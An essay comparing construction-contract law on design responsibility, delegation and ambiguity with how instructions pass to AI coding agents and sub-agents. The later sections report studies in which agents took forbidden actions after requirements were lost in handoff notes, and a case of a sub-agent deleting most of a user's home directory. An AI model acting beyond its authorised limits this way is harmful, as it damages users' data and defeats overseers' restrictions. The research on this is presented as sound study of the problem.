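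The contract board had rejected Balfour Beatty's claim for the thicker slab, reasoning that the company should have asked about the two figures before the award. The appeals court disagreed and sent the claim back to the board. It found the instruction to match the foundations definite enough to be a design specification, which meant the owner had warranted the thickness. Asking about the discrepancy would hardly have helped, since the slab had to be almost twice as thick as the larger figure.

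Balfour Beatty lost on the ventilation issue. It had to make the planned space taller because generators that met the ventilation requirements were too big to fit. But those requirements were a performance specification, and the owner had told bidders to assume compliance with them. Under the same contract, therefore, the contractor paid for this problem, while the owner had warranted against the other.

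In May 2025, the same court decided *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army*. The Army Corps of Engineers had hired Sheffield Korte to design and build an Army Reserve center in Maryland for $21,427,802. The conceptual drawings showed a stormwater facility in the northern part of the site, and Sheffield Korte bid on a centralized system, which collects the water in one place, such as a pond. It later said that local rules required a decentralized system, which uses many small features spread over the site, and asked for $1.8 million more. The Corps refused. It paid $418,406 toward the cost of meeting the local requirements, but then asked for that money back.

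Sheffield Korte lost both amounts. The drawings did not specify a type of system, described the facility as an approximation, and left its actual size and location to the contractor. The specification made Sheffield Korte responsible for permits and set local regulations as minimum design criteria. Because Sheffield Korte had that much discretion, this was a performance specification, and *Spearin* did not apply.

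The two decisions suggest that a general warning that a design is preliminary protects the owner less than leaving the specific decision to the contractor, though neither is binding precedent and both opinions are short. In Balfour Beatty, the documents included the general warning, but the drawing fixed the thickness of the slab. In Sheffield Korte, the drawing assigned the contractor the decision that caused the trouble.

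A party that requires a named product can be responsible for its failure even if the other party recommended it. In an Illinois case that Loulakis and McLaughlin describe, a subcontractor and its supplier recommended a particular glass wall system, and the general contractor made it the only system the subcontract allowed. The system could not meet the project's other technical requirements. The subcontractor still won $1.6 million because the general contractor had chosen to make the recommendation mandatory.

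According to the National Academies guide, an Alaskan contractor persuaded the Air Force to change the roof design for a hangar on a very windy island. The Air Force agreed on condition that the contractor guarantee the materials and workmanship for five years and verify that the roof could withstand an uplift of 80 pounds per square foot. The roof failed soon after installation, and the contractor paid for the repairs because it had replaced the owner's design with its own and made a promise about how the roof would perform.

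### When the contractor has also promised the result

An express promise can override *Spearin* even when the owner chose the product. Florida Construction Legal Updates reports a 2022 decision about exterior lights at a federal prison. The subcontract was based on one manufacturer's LED kits, and no other manufacturer offered similar ones. When the kits failed, the subcontractor argued that it had only installed what the contract called for. But it had also warranted that all equipment would be free from defects, and the court held it to that warranty. In the 2023 pipeline case described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Words Matter*, by contrast, the contract contained no express promise that the materials would work under the owner's design, and the contractor kept its *Spearin* defense.

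The leading English decision on this problem is *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017). E.ON, an energy company, hired MT Højgaard (MTH) to design and install the foundations for two offshore wind farms in the Solway Firth. Each foundation had a steel pile just over four meters across. A steel sleeve of about 120 tonnes, called a transition piece, fitted onto the pile, and grout held the two together.

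The contract required MTH to design the foundations according to J101, an international standard published by the certification agency DNV. J101's equation for the strength of the grouted joint included the height of the tiny irregularities on the steel surface, which help the grout to grip. The standard set this height at 0.00037 times the radius of the pile, or roughly three-quarters of a millimeter for these foundations, which was about ten times too high.

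The calculation indicated that the joints had more than enough strength, so MTH left out shear keys, which would apparently have prevented the failure. DNV, the independent certifier, approved the design. MTH finished the work in February 2009. Later that year, joints at a Dutch wind farm began to fail and DNV discovered its error. In April 2010 the transition pieces at Robin Rigg began to slip down their piles. The parties agreed on a repair cost of €26.25 million and left the courts to decide who should bear it.

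The trial judge found that MTH had not been negligent, but held it liable because a paragraph of E.ON's technical requirements stated that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement". The Court of Appeal reversed, calling the paragraph "too slender a thread" for a 20-year warranty and finding it inconsistent with the rest of the contract. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for E.ON.

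Lord Neuberger, who wrote the judgment, considered how to interpret a contract that prescribes a design and also requires a result the design cannot achieve. The two terms might be inconsistent, the contractor might have to improve the design wherever it falls short, or the promised result might apply only to the parts the owner left open. Each contract has to be interpreted on its own terms, but British and Canadian courts generally hold the contractor to the promised result. It was easier to hold MTH to the result because E.ON's contract described its requirements as minimums and made MTH responsible for identifying where the design had to exceed them.

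One of the earlier cases Lord Neuberger relied on involved a Canadian contractor that had built three roofs to the owner's faulty requirements and had also guaranteed that the work would remain weathertight. The contractor argued that its guarantee applied only as far as the owner's plans allowed. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the argument in 1966, and the contractor bore the cost of the repairs.

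### How far apart the two rules are, and the case for each

MTH and Spearin both followed faulty instructions, but MTH had to pay for the failure and Spearin recovered damages. The cases were decided in different countries, but they also differed in what the contractor had promised. MTH had promised a 20-year design, whereas Spearin had made no separate promise that the sewer would withstand a flood. Lord Neuberger also pointed out that MTH could have assumed a smoother steel surface without breaching its contract, so J101's figure left it free to build something stronger. On the American test, that figure looks less like a design specification than the government's instructions to Spearin, which fixed the sewer's dimensions, material and location. An American court might well have decided against MTH too, though American contractors can point to decisions such as *Balfour Beatty* that find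 a warranty in an unfinished design.

The clearest disagreement is over contracts in which the contractor promised only to follow the plans. Vella, Dracoulis and colleagues (2025), in *Spearin and Thorn*, compare *Spearin* with an English case from 1876, in which a contractor was replacing Blackfriars Bridge in London. The owner's specification called for wrought iron caissons, the large chambers used to build the foundations of the piers. The caissons did not work, and the contractor lost time and money because of the change of plan. The House of Lords found no implied warranty that the bridge could be built as specified. Some of the judges thought that a contractor that bids on a defective specification without checking it is alone to blame for its losses.

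The American rule rests mainly on what the Supreme Court of Washington described as "fairness based on control". A contractor that may not change the sewer's design should not have to pay if that design proves wrong. The rule also avoids duplicate reviews. If six bidders each spend $15,000 on an engineer to review the library's roof design, they spend $90,000 in total, when the owner could have paid for one review. The owner's designer also usually knows more than the bidders about the reasons for the design, just as the Navy's officials knew about the overflows.

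In favor of the English rule, Vella and colleagues argue that contractors can review the design before they sign. A contractor that doubts a design can decline to promise that it will work, or charge more for the promise. Texas courts long took a similar view, reasoning that a contractor could refuse to bid on designs it found unsatisfactory. The Texas legislature largely reversed that position with a law that took effect in September 2021. Contractors there are no longer responsible for defects in designs that others give them, but they must tell the owner about any defect they discover or should have discovered with ordinary diligence.

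The English approach is more convincing when the contractor has design skills and the freedom to use them, as MTH did. An owner that pays a specialist for a 20-year foundation has good reason to expect it to last 20 years. The approach is much less convincing for a small roofing firm that has three weeks to price somebody else's drawings. The firm could hire an engineer to check them, but the fee would be wasted on every job it failed to win.

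### Giving an AI agent a result or a procedure

The programmer who wants a room-reservation page can use the same four methods. The instruction might describe the code in detail, or require only that residents can reserve a room and that reservations never overlap. It might cite a standard, such as the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, or name the calendar software to use.

Suppose the programmer tells the agent to write a page that checks the table of reservations when a resident submits a request and, if the room is free at that hour, saves the new reservation. The agent writes exactly that. Then two residents request the same room within a fraction of a second. The page checks the table for the second resident before it has saved the first reservation, so it finds the room free both times and saves both reservations. If the programmer had instead required the agent to prevent overlapping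 reservations by any suitable means, the agent could have set up the database to reject the second one.

By *Spearin*'s reasoning, the instruction is at fault. An agent cannot pay damages, so the principle is mainly useful for deciding what to correct. If the agent departed from a sound procedure, the programmer should examine the agent. If it followed a faulty procedure exactly, the programmer should change the procedure, because a better agent might follow it just as exactly. Developers who train agents should make the same distinction, since penalizing an agent for a failure that its instructions made unavoidable could teach it to disregard instructions.

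That doesn't excuse an agent that recognizes the flaw and doesn't report it. Such double booking is a familiar programming problem, so a capable model may well notice it. It is reasonable to borrow the Texas rule here, so that the agent isn't responsible for the programmer's design but should report a defect that ordinary diligence would reveal.

Specifying only the result has its own weakness, because somebody has to check the result. A test that makes one reservation at a time would pass the faulty page. Likewise, the 20-year roof may look sound at handover even if it is faulty.

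Specification-driven development is an attempt to write more of this down. Programmers keep a written specification, and agents generate the code from it. In Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, both released in 2025, the model turns a short request into a list of requirements, then a technical design, then a list of tasks. The programmer can correct each document before the agent writes the code. The requirements are mostly performance specifications and the technical design is mostly a design specification, so together they form a mixed specification much like the one for the bridge piles.

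The difference is that the agent has usually drafted the design. A programmer who skims ten pages and approves them is in a similar position to the Air Force when it accepted the contractor's roof. Approval alone is a poor reason to treat the design as the programmer's. But if the programmer rewrites the draft to require checking the table and then saving, that part of the design is the programmer's, even if the agent first suggested it. It would help to record who introduced each requirement and whether the agent was free to change it.

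An instruction that combines a result with a procedure should also make clear which one prevails if they conflict. Under Lord Neuberger's approach, the agent would often improve on the procedure. That is useful when the agent finds a safer way to save a reservation, but risky when it decides to rebuild the town's database to prevent overlaps. Under the 2017 wording of A201, the agent would propose an alternative and use it unless the programmer objected, which suits changes that are easy to undo. For anything that could destroy records or send messages to residents, the 2007 wording would be better, because the agent would stop and wait for written instructions.

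## Delegated design: when the contractor's engineer completes the design

Suppose the library's reading room will have a glass wall two stories high. The architect knows how it should look and how much wind it must withstand, but the firms that make such walls know more about the aluminum frames that hold the glass. Under delegated design, the owner's designer sets the criteria, and a licensed engineer working for the contractor or a subcontractor completes the design to meet them. Walsh explains in *Blurred boundaries*, a guide for architects, that a design team could engineer the frames itself, but because it has little practice with such systems, it would probably allow overly cautious safety margins and make the frames heavier than necessary.

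### Section 3.12.10 of A201

Under the AIA's A201, a contractor doesn't have to provide architectural or engineering services unless the contract documents specifically require them for part of the work, or the contractor needs them for its own means and methods, for example to design temporary supports under a floor.

The owner and the architect must first specify all the performance and design criteria for the glass wall. The two differ in the same way as performance and design specifications. For example, the architect might require frames that are no more than six inches deep (a design criterion) and can withstand a wind pressure of 40 pounds per square foot (a performance criterion).

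The contractor then has an appropriately licensed professional do the design, who must sign and seal every drawing, calculation and specification he or she prepares. If a drafter at the glass company prepares the detailed drawings, those drawings must carry the professional's written approval.

The architect reviews these documents only to check that they conform to the information given and the design concept in the contract documents, and doesn't have to repeat the calculations. *Trends in Design Assist and Design Delegation*, by Foltz, Harrison and colleagues, quotes the equivalent clause from the Engineers Joint Contract Documents Committee, which is more explicit. That clause has the reviewing engineer confirm that the contractor's designers used the specified criteria.

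The contractor may rely on the design criteria being adequate and accurate, and the owner and architect may rely on the work of the contractor's engineer if they specified the criteria it had to satisfy. If the architect specifies a wind pressure of 40 pounds per square foot on a site that needs 60, the contractor can point to that figure when the wall fails. If the figure was right and the engineer miscalculated, the owner and architect can point to the sealed calculations. But if nobody specified a wind pressure, the owner and architect have a much weaker claim to have relied on the seal.

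The architect also remains responsible for asking for something possible. Walsh gives the example of a glass wall with unbraced vertical frames three stories high and four inches deep, which no existing technology could achieve. Someone must also make sure that the delegated part fits the rest of the building. Foltz and colleagues write that in New York, the delegating designer must determine in writing that the result conforms to the overall design and can be integrated into the project. New York also limits delegation to ancillary components, and some jurisdictions don't allow it at all.

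Delegation adds to the contractor's risk. AIA Contract Documents' *What Contractors Need to Know About Delegated Design in Construction* (2022) advises contractors to consider professional liability insurance and warns that they may lose the protection of the *Spearin* rule.

The contract has to make clear whether the owner delegated the design, because so much depends on it. Foltz and colleagues describe a church whose underground rain tank collapsed, delaying the opening by several months. The engineer who had designed the system for the church argued that the contractor had taken over responsibility for the tank's design. The court disagreed, because the contract did not require the contractor to provide sealed drawings and flaws in the engineer's own design had caused the collapse.

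### Three ways to design a steel connection

Engineers have long delegated the design of steel connections, so AIA Contract Documents' *Delegated Design, What Does It Really Mean?* (2024) is too broad when it gives structural engineering as an example of something that cannot be delegated. A connection is a joint, such as where a beam meets a column, including its plates, bolts and welds. The structural engineer of record, who is responsible for the frame as a whole, chooses the beams and columns. The fabricator, which cuts, drills and welds the steel, often knows the cheapest way to join them in its own shop.

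The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) Code of Standard Practice requires the engineer of record to choose one of three options for each connection. AISC's *Requirements for Connections* (2025) reprints the rule with its commentary.

| Option | Who completes the connection | What the engineer of record supplies | What the fabricator returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer of record | The complete design, including the size, grade and position of every plate, bolt and weld | Shop drawings |
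| 2 | An experienced steel detailer, who selects or completes it without practicing engineering | Connection criteria, with tables or schematic details to work from | Shop drawings, usually without calculations |
| 3 | A licensed engineer working for the fabricator | Connection criteria | Sample calculations early on, then shop drawings with the full supporting information |

Modern Steel Construction's *Connection Design Options in the Real World* (2011) compares the options. Option 1 leaves little room for confusion but makes it harder to use the fabricator's knowledge. Option 2 works well for ordinary joints that already appear in published tables. Option 3 entered the Code only in 2010, although the industry had used it in various forms for decades. It lets the connection engineer design for a particular shop, but vague or overly cautious criteria can make connections heavier than the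 building needs.

The criteria for Options 2 and 3 include a sketch of the intended arrangement, any restrictions on the type of connection, and the forces the connection must carry. The engineer of record must also say whether those forces are "service-level" or "factored", which of two design methods to use, and what supporting information to send back.

Leaving out that last item could be dangerous. Suppose the end of a beam carries 20,000 pounds from the weight of the building and 30,000 pounds from people and books. The service-level load is simply the total, 50,000 pounds. A common American formula for factored loads multiplies the first figure by 1.2 and the second by 1.6 to provide a safety margin:

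1.2 × 20,000 + 1.6 × 30,000 = 72,000 pounds

If a drawing gives a load only as "50,000 pounds" and the fabricator's engineer mistakes this unfactored load for a factored one, the connection will be about 30% weaker than it should be. This can happen even if the engineer's arithmetic is correct and the seal is genuine.

The Code is equally precise about transfer forces, which pass through a joint from one member to another. An engineer of record might list only the largest force in each member, but those maximums can come from different conditions, such as wind from the east and wind from the west, and may never occur together. The fabricator's engineer then cannot work out what passes through the joint, so the engineer of record has to state the transfer forces separately.

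Under Option 3, the fabricator sends sample calculations early so that the engineer of record can correct a misunderstanding before it affects hundreds of joints. The connection engineer later confirms in writing that the shop drawings incorporate the designs properly. Neither this confirmation nor a seal replaces approval by the engineer of record, who knows the structure as a whole. AISC discourages requiring a seal on every sheet because it may create confusion about who designed what. Similar confusion contributed to the 1981 collapse of the Hyatt Regency hotel walkways in Kansas City.

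### Design-assist: advice before construction

In design-assist, a specialist subcontractor advises the design team on cost, details and ease of construction before the construction contract begins. Walsh describes a laboratory in New York City with a glass façade crossed by diagonal fins, which shaded the building and were central to its appearance. The architects had planned trapezoidal panes to follow the diagonals. The subcontractor found these far too expensive and suggested rectangular panes with decorative strips glued to both faces. The architects accepted the strips on the inside but doubted that glued fins would last outdoors. In the final design, metal tabs held the outside fins.

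The architects could reject the glued fins because design-assist is only advice. If they had accepted the fins and a design error had later made them fall off, the architects would have been responsible, even though the subcontractor had suggested and installed them. Under delegated design, the subcontractor's engineer is responsible for meeting the criteria.

The same firm often advises the architect early on and later engineers the design, and its responsibility changes when it signs the construction contract. If its early advice leads the architect to specify a bad criterion and its engineer later designs to that criterion correctly, Walsh expects the architect to be responsible for a failure. The firm would probably be responsible if the criterion was good but the engineering was wrong.

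The combination can also leave the firm with less protection than it expected. Foltz and colleagues describe a steel fabricator that took on both roles for a canopy over Hard Rock Stadium in Florida, including the design of all the connections, for a fixed $77 million. It later asked for more than $100 million extra, partly because the preliminary drawings lacked information. But when it bid, it knew the design was incomplete, and it had agreed to help finish it. The case settled on terms favorable to the owner after a week of trial, so the court never ruled on the claim.

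### The façade of Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread rapidly over cladding added during a recent refurbishment. The client for that work was the Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), which managed the borough's housing. Studio E was the architect, Exova the fire safety consultant, Rydon the contractor and Harley the cladding subcontractor. This was an English design-and-build project, so A201's rules on delegation did not apply, but the design of the façade similarly depended on several firms.

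The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that the main cause of the rapid spread was the decision to use aluminum composite panels with a core of polyethylene, a combustible plastic. Each firm had a reason to think that somebody else was looking after fire safety:

- Studio E told the Inquiry that its role was to guide the building's appearance and that fire safety and compliance lay with others, as Dezeen reports. According to RIBA Journal, it treated consultants and subcontractors as solely responsible for their own work and assumed that the work met the required standard.
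- Rydon saw itself as little more than "the conductor of a large and varied orchestra", in the Inquiry's words, which The Independent quotes. It employed nobody with the knowledge and skills to design the refurbishment.
- Exova said that it had no part in choosing the cladding and had not designed or approved it. Its lawyer argued that Rydon had deliberately left it out of the design team, according to ITV News' *Grenfell Tower final report* (2024).
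- Harley, like Studio E and Rydon, failed to identify its own responsibilities and assumed that someone else was dealing with matters affecting fire safety.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that everyone involved in choosing the materials for the external wall thought responsibility for their safety "lay with someone else". In the same passage, quoted in Construction Management's *The companies blamed for the Grenfell disaster*, the Inquiry criticized Studio E, Rydon and Harley for "a casual approach to contractual relations".

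The Inquiry did not accept these assumptions as excuses. It held that Studio E had an overriding obligation to ensure the materials were suitable. Building reports that the Inquiry accepted that Exova had been badly briefed, but found that its work still fell far below the standard of a reasonably competent fire engineer. Exova had drafted a fire safety strategy for the refurbished tower but never completed it, and according to Inside Housing, nobody responsible for drafting it had visited the building.

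The firms also lacked a shared criterion. The law required the external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately. Official guidance offered two ways to show this, either by following set limits on materials or by passing a large-scale fire test. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry noted that most witnesses on the design either thought the project had taken the first route or did not know which route it had taken. The panels had passed neither check, and the borough's building control department did not catch the problem. In September 2014 the department received drawings that still showed zinc cladding, although the team had been considering the composite panels for months. The officer in charge accepted that he should have rejected the application for lack of information.

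Clearer contracts might have exposed the gap, but the Inquiry also blamed the incompetence of the people and organizations involved. A firm that doesn't realize a panel is dangerous may also not see that it is responsible for the panel.

### Passing a task from one AI agent to another

The programmer's agent may also divide the work on the reservations page among sub-agents, with one setting up the database, another writing the page, and a third handling confirmation emails. The first agent is then in roughly the architect's position, because it has to give each sub-agent enough information to do its part and check that the parts work together.

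Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, argue that delegation involves more than dividing up the work. It also transfers authority and responsibility, so the specification that travels with a task should define:

- the sub-agent's role and how much it may decide for itself, including whether it may delegate further;
- the resources and private data it may use;
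- how often it must report, and what shows that it is capable of the task;
- how somebody will verify the result, and what happens if the sub-agent breaches the agreement.

Their strictest requirement is "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent should keep dividing it until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test. The database sub-agent's task would easily meet this requirement, since a test can try to save two overlapping reservations. The page's ease of use for elderly residents is much harder to divide into testable pieces.

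Besides checking each piece, the coordinating agent needs something like New York's rule that the person who delegates must determine that the parts fit together. The page sub-agent might assume the database rejects overlapping reservations, while the database sub-agent assumes the page checks for them. Both could pass their own tests, and residents could still book the same room twice.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a small misunderstanding can pass through a long chain of delegation if each agent carries out any request that isn't plainly forbidden. They want agents to question a request or ask for human verification when the context makes it ambiguous.

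### Experiments on requirements lost between agents

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models build agents for businesses, measured one kind of information loss in delegation. A coordinating agent had the name of the field in which uploaded documents would arrive, "file_data". It delegated the programming to a sub-agent that could see only the coordinator's written instructions and any saved files. In 29 of 292 builds, the coordinator did not pass on the field name.

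Among the tasks that involved uploads, the rate was 23%. In one build, the sub-agent guessed several other names, so the finished program never received the contract it was supposed to review. On that type of task, builds with the loss averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others.

Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost the field name, so this problem may become less common as models improve. But a field name is unusually easy to trace, and Srivastava and colleagues suspect that other context was lost too. They plan to give the sub-agent the specification as a file. Construction already works this way. The AIA's standard subcontract adopts A201 itself, so a subcontractor doesn't have to depend on the contractor's summary.

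A requirement can also remain in the text but lose its effect. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift". *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office tasks, such as sending a summary to a vendor before the security team has approved it. One model call correctly identified the missing approval, a second wrote a handoff note, and a third chose what to do.

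When the note stated the restriction directly, the last agent never took the forbidden action. In one of the weakened versions, the note left the unresolved approval for the next agent to deal with but didn't name who was responsible, and the agent took the forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. This resembles Grenfell, where people knew about the fire safety issue but nobody took responsibility for it.

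The researchers also restored four items to 64 of the handoff notes: that the work must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the last agent to check for authorization reduced them to 1.6%, but left the note defective for any other agent that might use it.

These results help show what a handoff should contain, but the percentages don't measure how often agents lose requirements in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues chose the distortions and told the last agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. *MasDrift* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for whether a user's restrictions survive delegation, describes a more serious case in which a sub-agent deleted most of a user's home directory.

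### What a seal and a license add

An engineer's seal shows that a licensed person oversaw the design and takes responsibility for it. The license is evidence of training, and the state enforces the requirement to have one. In New York, practicing a licensed profession without authorization is a felony. Foltz and colleagues explain that the engineer can be personally liable if the design endangers the building's occupants. The engineer therefore has good reason to refuse to seal a calculation that rests on a doubtful load.

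A sub-agent can write "I have checked the calculations" without having anything comparable at stake. If it runs on the same model as the coordinating agent, the two may also overlook the same errors. Tomašev and colleagues propose digital certificates of an agent's skills. These could replace some of the evidence that a license provides, but they don't make anyone responsible for a particular piece of work.

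A coordinating agent therefore has less reason to rely on a sub-agent's word than an architect has to rely on sealed calculations. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes stricter rules for handoffs. Under these rules, the receiving agent gets references to the original records, including obligations, evidence and unresolved items. It must obtain its own authority for the task and recheck the evidence before using it. A verification agent may not conclude that a design is sound just because a program finished running.

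## How gaps and contradictions in the documents are read

Suppose the library's floor plan shows door 14 leading from the children's room to the courtyard. The door schedule, a table on another sheet that gives each door's size, material, fire rating and lock, omits door 14. The contractor priced the doors from the schedule, so its bid includes nothing for that door. The town wants the door, with an electronic lock. Four of the other outside doors have electronic locks and two have ordinary ones. The door would cost $4,000 with an ordinary lock, and an electronic lock would add $2,500.

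American courts and contract boards have a fairly settled sequence of rules for deciding who pays. They begin with the documents, then consider outside evidence, and look at who caused an ambiguity only if a real one remains. They don't always keep to this sequence, and many disputes end at the first or second rule.

### Reading the documents together

A tribunal reads the documents as a whole and prefers an interpretation that gives every part some purpose. The AIA's A201 applies the same idea by making the contract documents complementary, so a requirement in one of them binds the contractor as if it appeared in all of them. Door 14 is on the plan, so the contractor must provide it even though the schedule omits it. Other sheets may confirm this. If the electrical drawings put an exit sign above the opening and the landscape drawings show a path leading to it, leaving out the door would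 make the sign and the path pointless.

A201 also rules out some arguments based on how the documents are arranged or worded. The division of the specifications into sections doesn't determine which subcontractor does what, so the contractor must still get a lock wired even if the door supplier and the electrician each left it to the other. The documents often omit words such as "all" for brevity, and the omission doesn't change the meaning, so a note that "exterior doors shall have closers" applies to every exterior door, including door 14.

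### What the contractor has to infer

The plan shows a door but gives few details of it. Under section 1.2.1 of A201, the documents are meant to include everything needed to complete the work properly. The contractor must do what is consistent with them and "reasonably inferable from them as being necessary to produce the indicated results". Door 14 therefore comes with a frame, hinges and some kind of lock, and if the drawings give the wall a fire rating, the contractor can infer that the door needs a compatible one.

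DFARS 252.236-7001, a clause long used in Defense Department construction contracts, has a similar effect. It requires the contractor to perform omitted or misdescribed details that are "manifestly necessary to carry out the intent" of the drawings and specifications. It also covers details that contractors customarily perform, so it can require work that A201 would not.

Contractors object that the word "inferable" requires them to guess what the architect intended. A bidder that includes money for every unstated item will probably lose to one that doesn't. The architect also has an interest in finding that a forgotten item was inferable.

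A201 is usually read as referring to the results the documents indicate, which a competent builder can see, not to what the architect privately had in mind. The contractor reviews the documents as a contractor, not as a licensed designer, and doesn't have to check that they comply with the building code. If the code requires a second exit from the children's room and no drawing shows one, the contractor doesn't have to infer it but must report the problem if it notices.

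That answer works well for hinges but less well for the lock. The "indicated result" could be a door that locks or a door that opens with the staff's access cards, and the clause doesn't determine how specifically to describe it. The other doors have four electronic locks and two ordinary ones, so either inference is reasonable.

### Order of precedence

Some contracts rank their documents. Under the long-standing federal clause, FAR 52.236-21, the specifications govern if they differ from the drawings. FIDIC's Red Book also ranks the specification above the drawings. Article 1 of A201 sets no such order, so an owner who wants one has to add it.

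Adding a ranking of the documents wouldn't help with door 14. A201 counts schedules as drawings, so the floor plan and the door schedule would have the same rank. Moving the schedule into the specifications might not help the contractor either. The federal clause treats an item that appears in only the drawings or only the specifications as if it appeared in both, and it applies the ranking only where the two conflict. Leaving door 14 off the schedule is an omission, so the ranking might not apply. It would apply if the schedule had the entry "door 14: deleted", because that would contradict the plan.

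If a precedence clause settles a conflict between documents, the bidder may not have to ask about it. In *Hensel Phelps Construction Co. v. United States* (1989), the Federal Circuit allowed a contractor to rely on such a clause, even though a bidder would ordinarily have to inquire about an obvious conflict. But the higher-ranking document may have been prepared less carefully. Architects often reuse specifications from earlier jobs, whereas someone had to draw the library's plans specifically for that building.

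### Trade custom

Under A201, a word with a well-known technical or construction meaning has that meaning unless the documents provide otherwise. But a judge may not realize that an ordinary-looking phrase has a technical meaning.

In *Metric Constructors, Inc. v. NASA* (1999), the specifications for a facility for space station work at the Kennedy Space Center required the contractor, Metric, to install new lamps just before completion. NASA took this to mean that Metric had to replace every lamp. Metric offered evidence that the trade understood such a requirement as a duty to replace only the lamps that no longer worked. The contract board found the wording clear and refused to consider the evidence.

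The Federal Circuit reversed. It held that a tribunal may consider trade practice when deciding whether apparently plain words have a second meaning, provided the contractor reasonably relied on that meaning. A tribunal can therefore consider trade practice before anyone has declared the contract ambiguous, which is one reason the sequence of rules is only approximate. But a contractor can't use trade practice to contradict terms that are clear even to people in the trade.

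For door 14, the contractor might prove that door suppliers always price from the schedule, but that probably wouldn't help, because it shows how suppliers bid rather than what the plan means. Proof that library builders normally put ordinary locks on courtyard doors would be more useful, since it bears on what a builder would infer from an incomplete description.

### Obvious and hidden ambiguities

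Lawyers call an ambiguity "patent" if it is so obvious that a bidder should ask about it, and "latent" if a reasonable bidder could miss it. The leading case is *Beacon Construction Co. v. United States* (1963), a dispute over weatherstripping on a government housing project. The Court of Claims said that a bidder who comes across an obvious and significant omission or discrepancy must consult the government "if he intends to bridge the crevasse in his own favor", but it did not expect bidders to ask about every possible doubt.

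The rule stops a bidder from keeping quiet about a contradiction, winning with a low price and then claiming extra money. It also protects the other bidders, because an answer before the bids are due lets everyone price the same work.

What counts as obvious depends on what a reasonable bidder would have noticed, so a contractor isn't excused by proving that it overlooked the problem. If door 14 is on the plan but missing from the schedule, the ambiguity is probably patent in a library with 22 doors, but it might not be in a hospital with 1,400. It is hard to predict which ambiguities will count as patent. In the Balfour Beatty dispute over the thickness of a slab, the board and the appeals court disagreed about whether the company should have asked. The lock on door 14 is more likely to be a latent ambiguity, because no two sheets visibly contradict each other about it.

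### Reading against the drafter

An American tribunal will usually decide against the party that wrote the documents if the ambiguity is latent, the contractor's interpretation is reasonable, and the contractor relied on that interpretation when it bid. This rule is called *contra proferentem*. To show that it relied on its interpretation, the library's contractor would need something like a bid worksheet that lists an ordinary lock. It would then probably collect $2,500 for the electronic lock but bear the $4,000 cost of the door, which it should have asked about.

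This last rule places the loss on the party that could have prevented it by writing more clearly, and isn't really a way to discover what the parties meant. English courts give it much less weight. In *Persimmon Homes Ltd v Ove Arup & Partners Ltd* (2017), the Court of Appeal saw only a very limited role for it in commercial contracts between parties of equal bargaining power.

### OpenAI's chain of command

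AI companies have written rules of interpretation for their models too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), its public description of how its models should behave, contains a "chain of command" that works as an order of precedence. Every instruction has a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. The comparisons with construction in this table are loose.

| Level | Source of the instruction | Nearest counterpart in construction |
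|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec itself. Nobody can override it in a conversation. | The building code, which owner and contractor can't waive |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary these rules by product or by the user's age | Extra code provisions for schools or hospitals |
| Developer | The business that builds a product on the model | The owner's standing conditions for all its jobs |
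| User | The person who gives the task | The owner's requirements for this building |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can displace | Trade custom |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | Information about the site |

When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one governs. If the programmer first limits reservations to two hours and later changes the limit to three, the agent should use three. If it is unclear to the model whether the user has changed the subject, it should assume the earlier context still matters if that is plausible.

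An order of precedence in a building contract ranks documents that mostly come from one side, and a tribunal can apply it almost mechanically. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the parties giving instructions, and a lower party's instruction is overridden if it conflicts with either the wording or the implied intent of a higher one's. In one of its examples, a developer has set up an assistant for recipes and a user asks for sports news. The developer never prohibited sports, but the model should still decline because the request is outside what the developer evidently wanted.

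The Model Spec also has close counterparts to the other rules. The model should consider an instruction's intent and context, but never pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically dictate, which is similar to A201's limit on what a contractor must infer. It should also assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. If the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", the model should lean toward asking before it does anything that could have serious consequences. This adds a test of consequences to the *Beacon* rule, and it suits agents better than the original because asking about an easily reversed choice may waste more time than guessing wrong.

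The chain of command has no equivalent of the rule that ambiguities are read against the drafter. An agent shouldn't adopt that rule while it works, because it could then choose whichever reasonable interpretation took the least effort. The rule is more useful afterwards, to whoever evaluates the agent. If the agent reasonably interpreted an instruction with a latent ambiguity, the ambiguity is a reason to rewrite the instruction, as a faulty procedure would be.

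OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company writes down so many defaults even though a capable model could work out much for itself. Defaults let people predict what a model will do without writing out every preference, and intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make between values. OpenAI expects ambiguity to cause more problems as models become more capable and widely used.

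### What the October 2026 revision says about intent

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, organized around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

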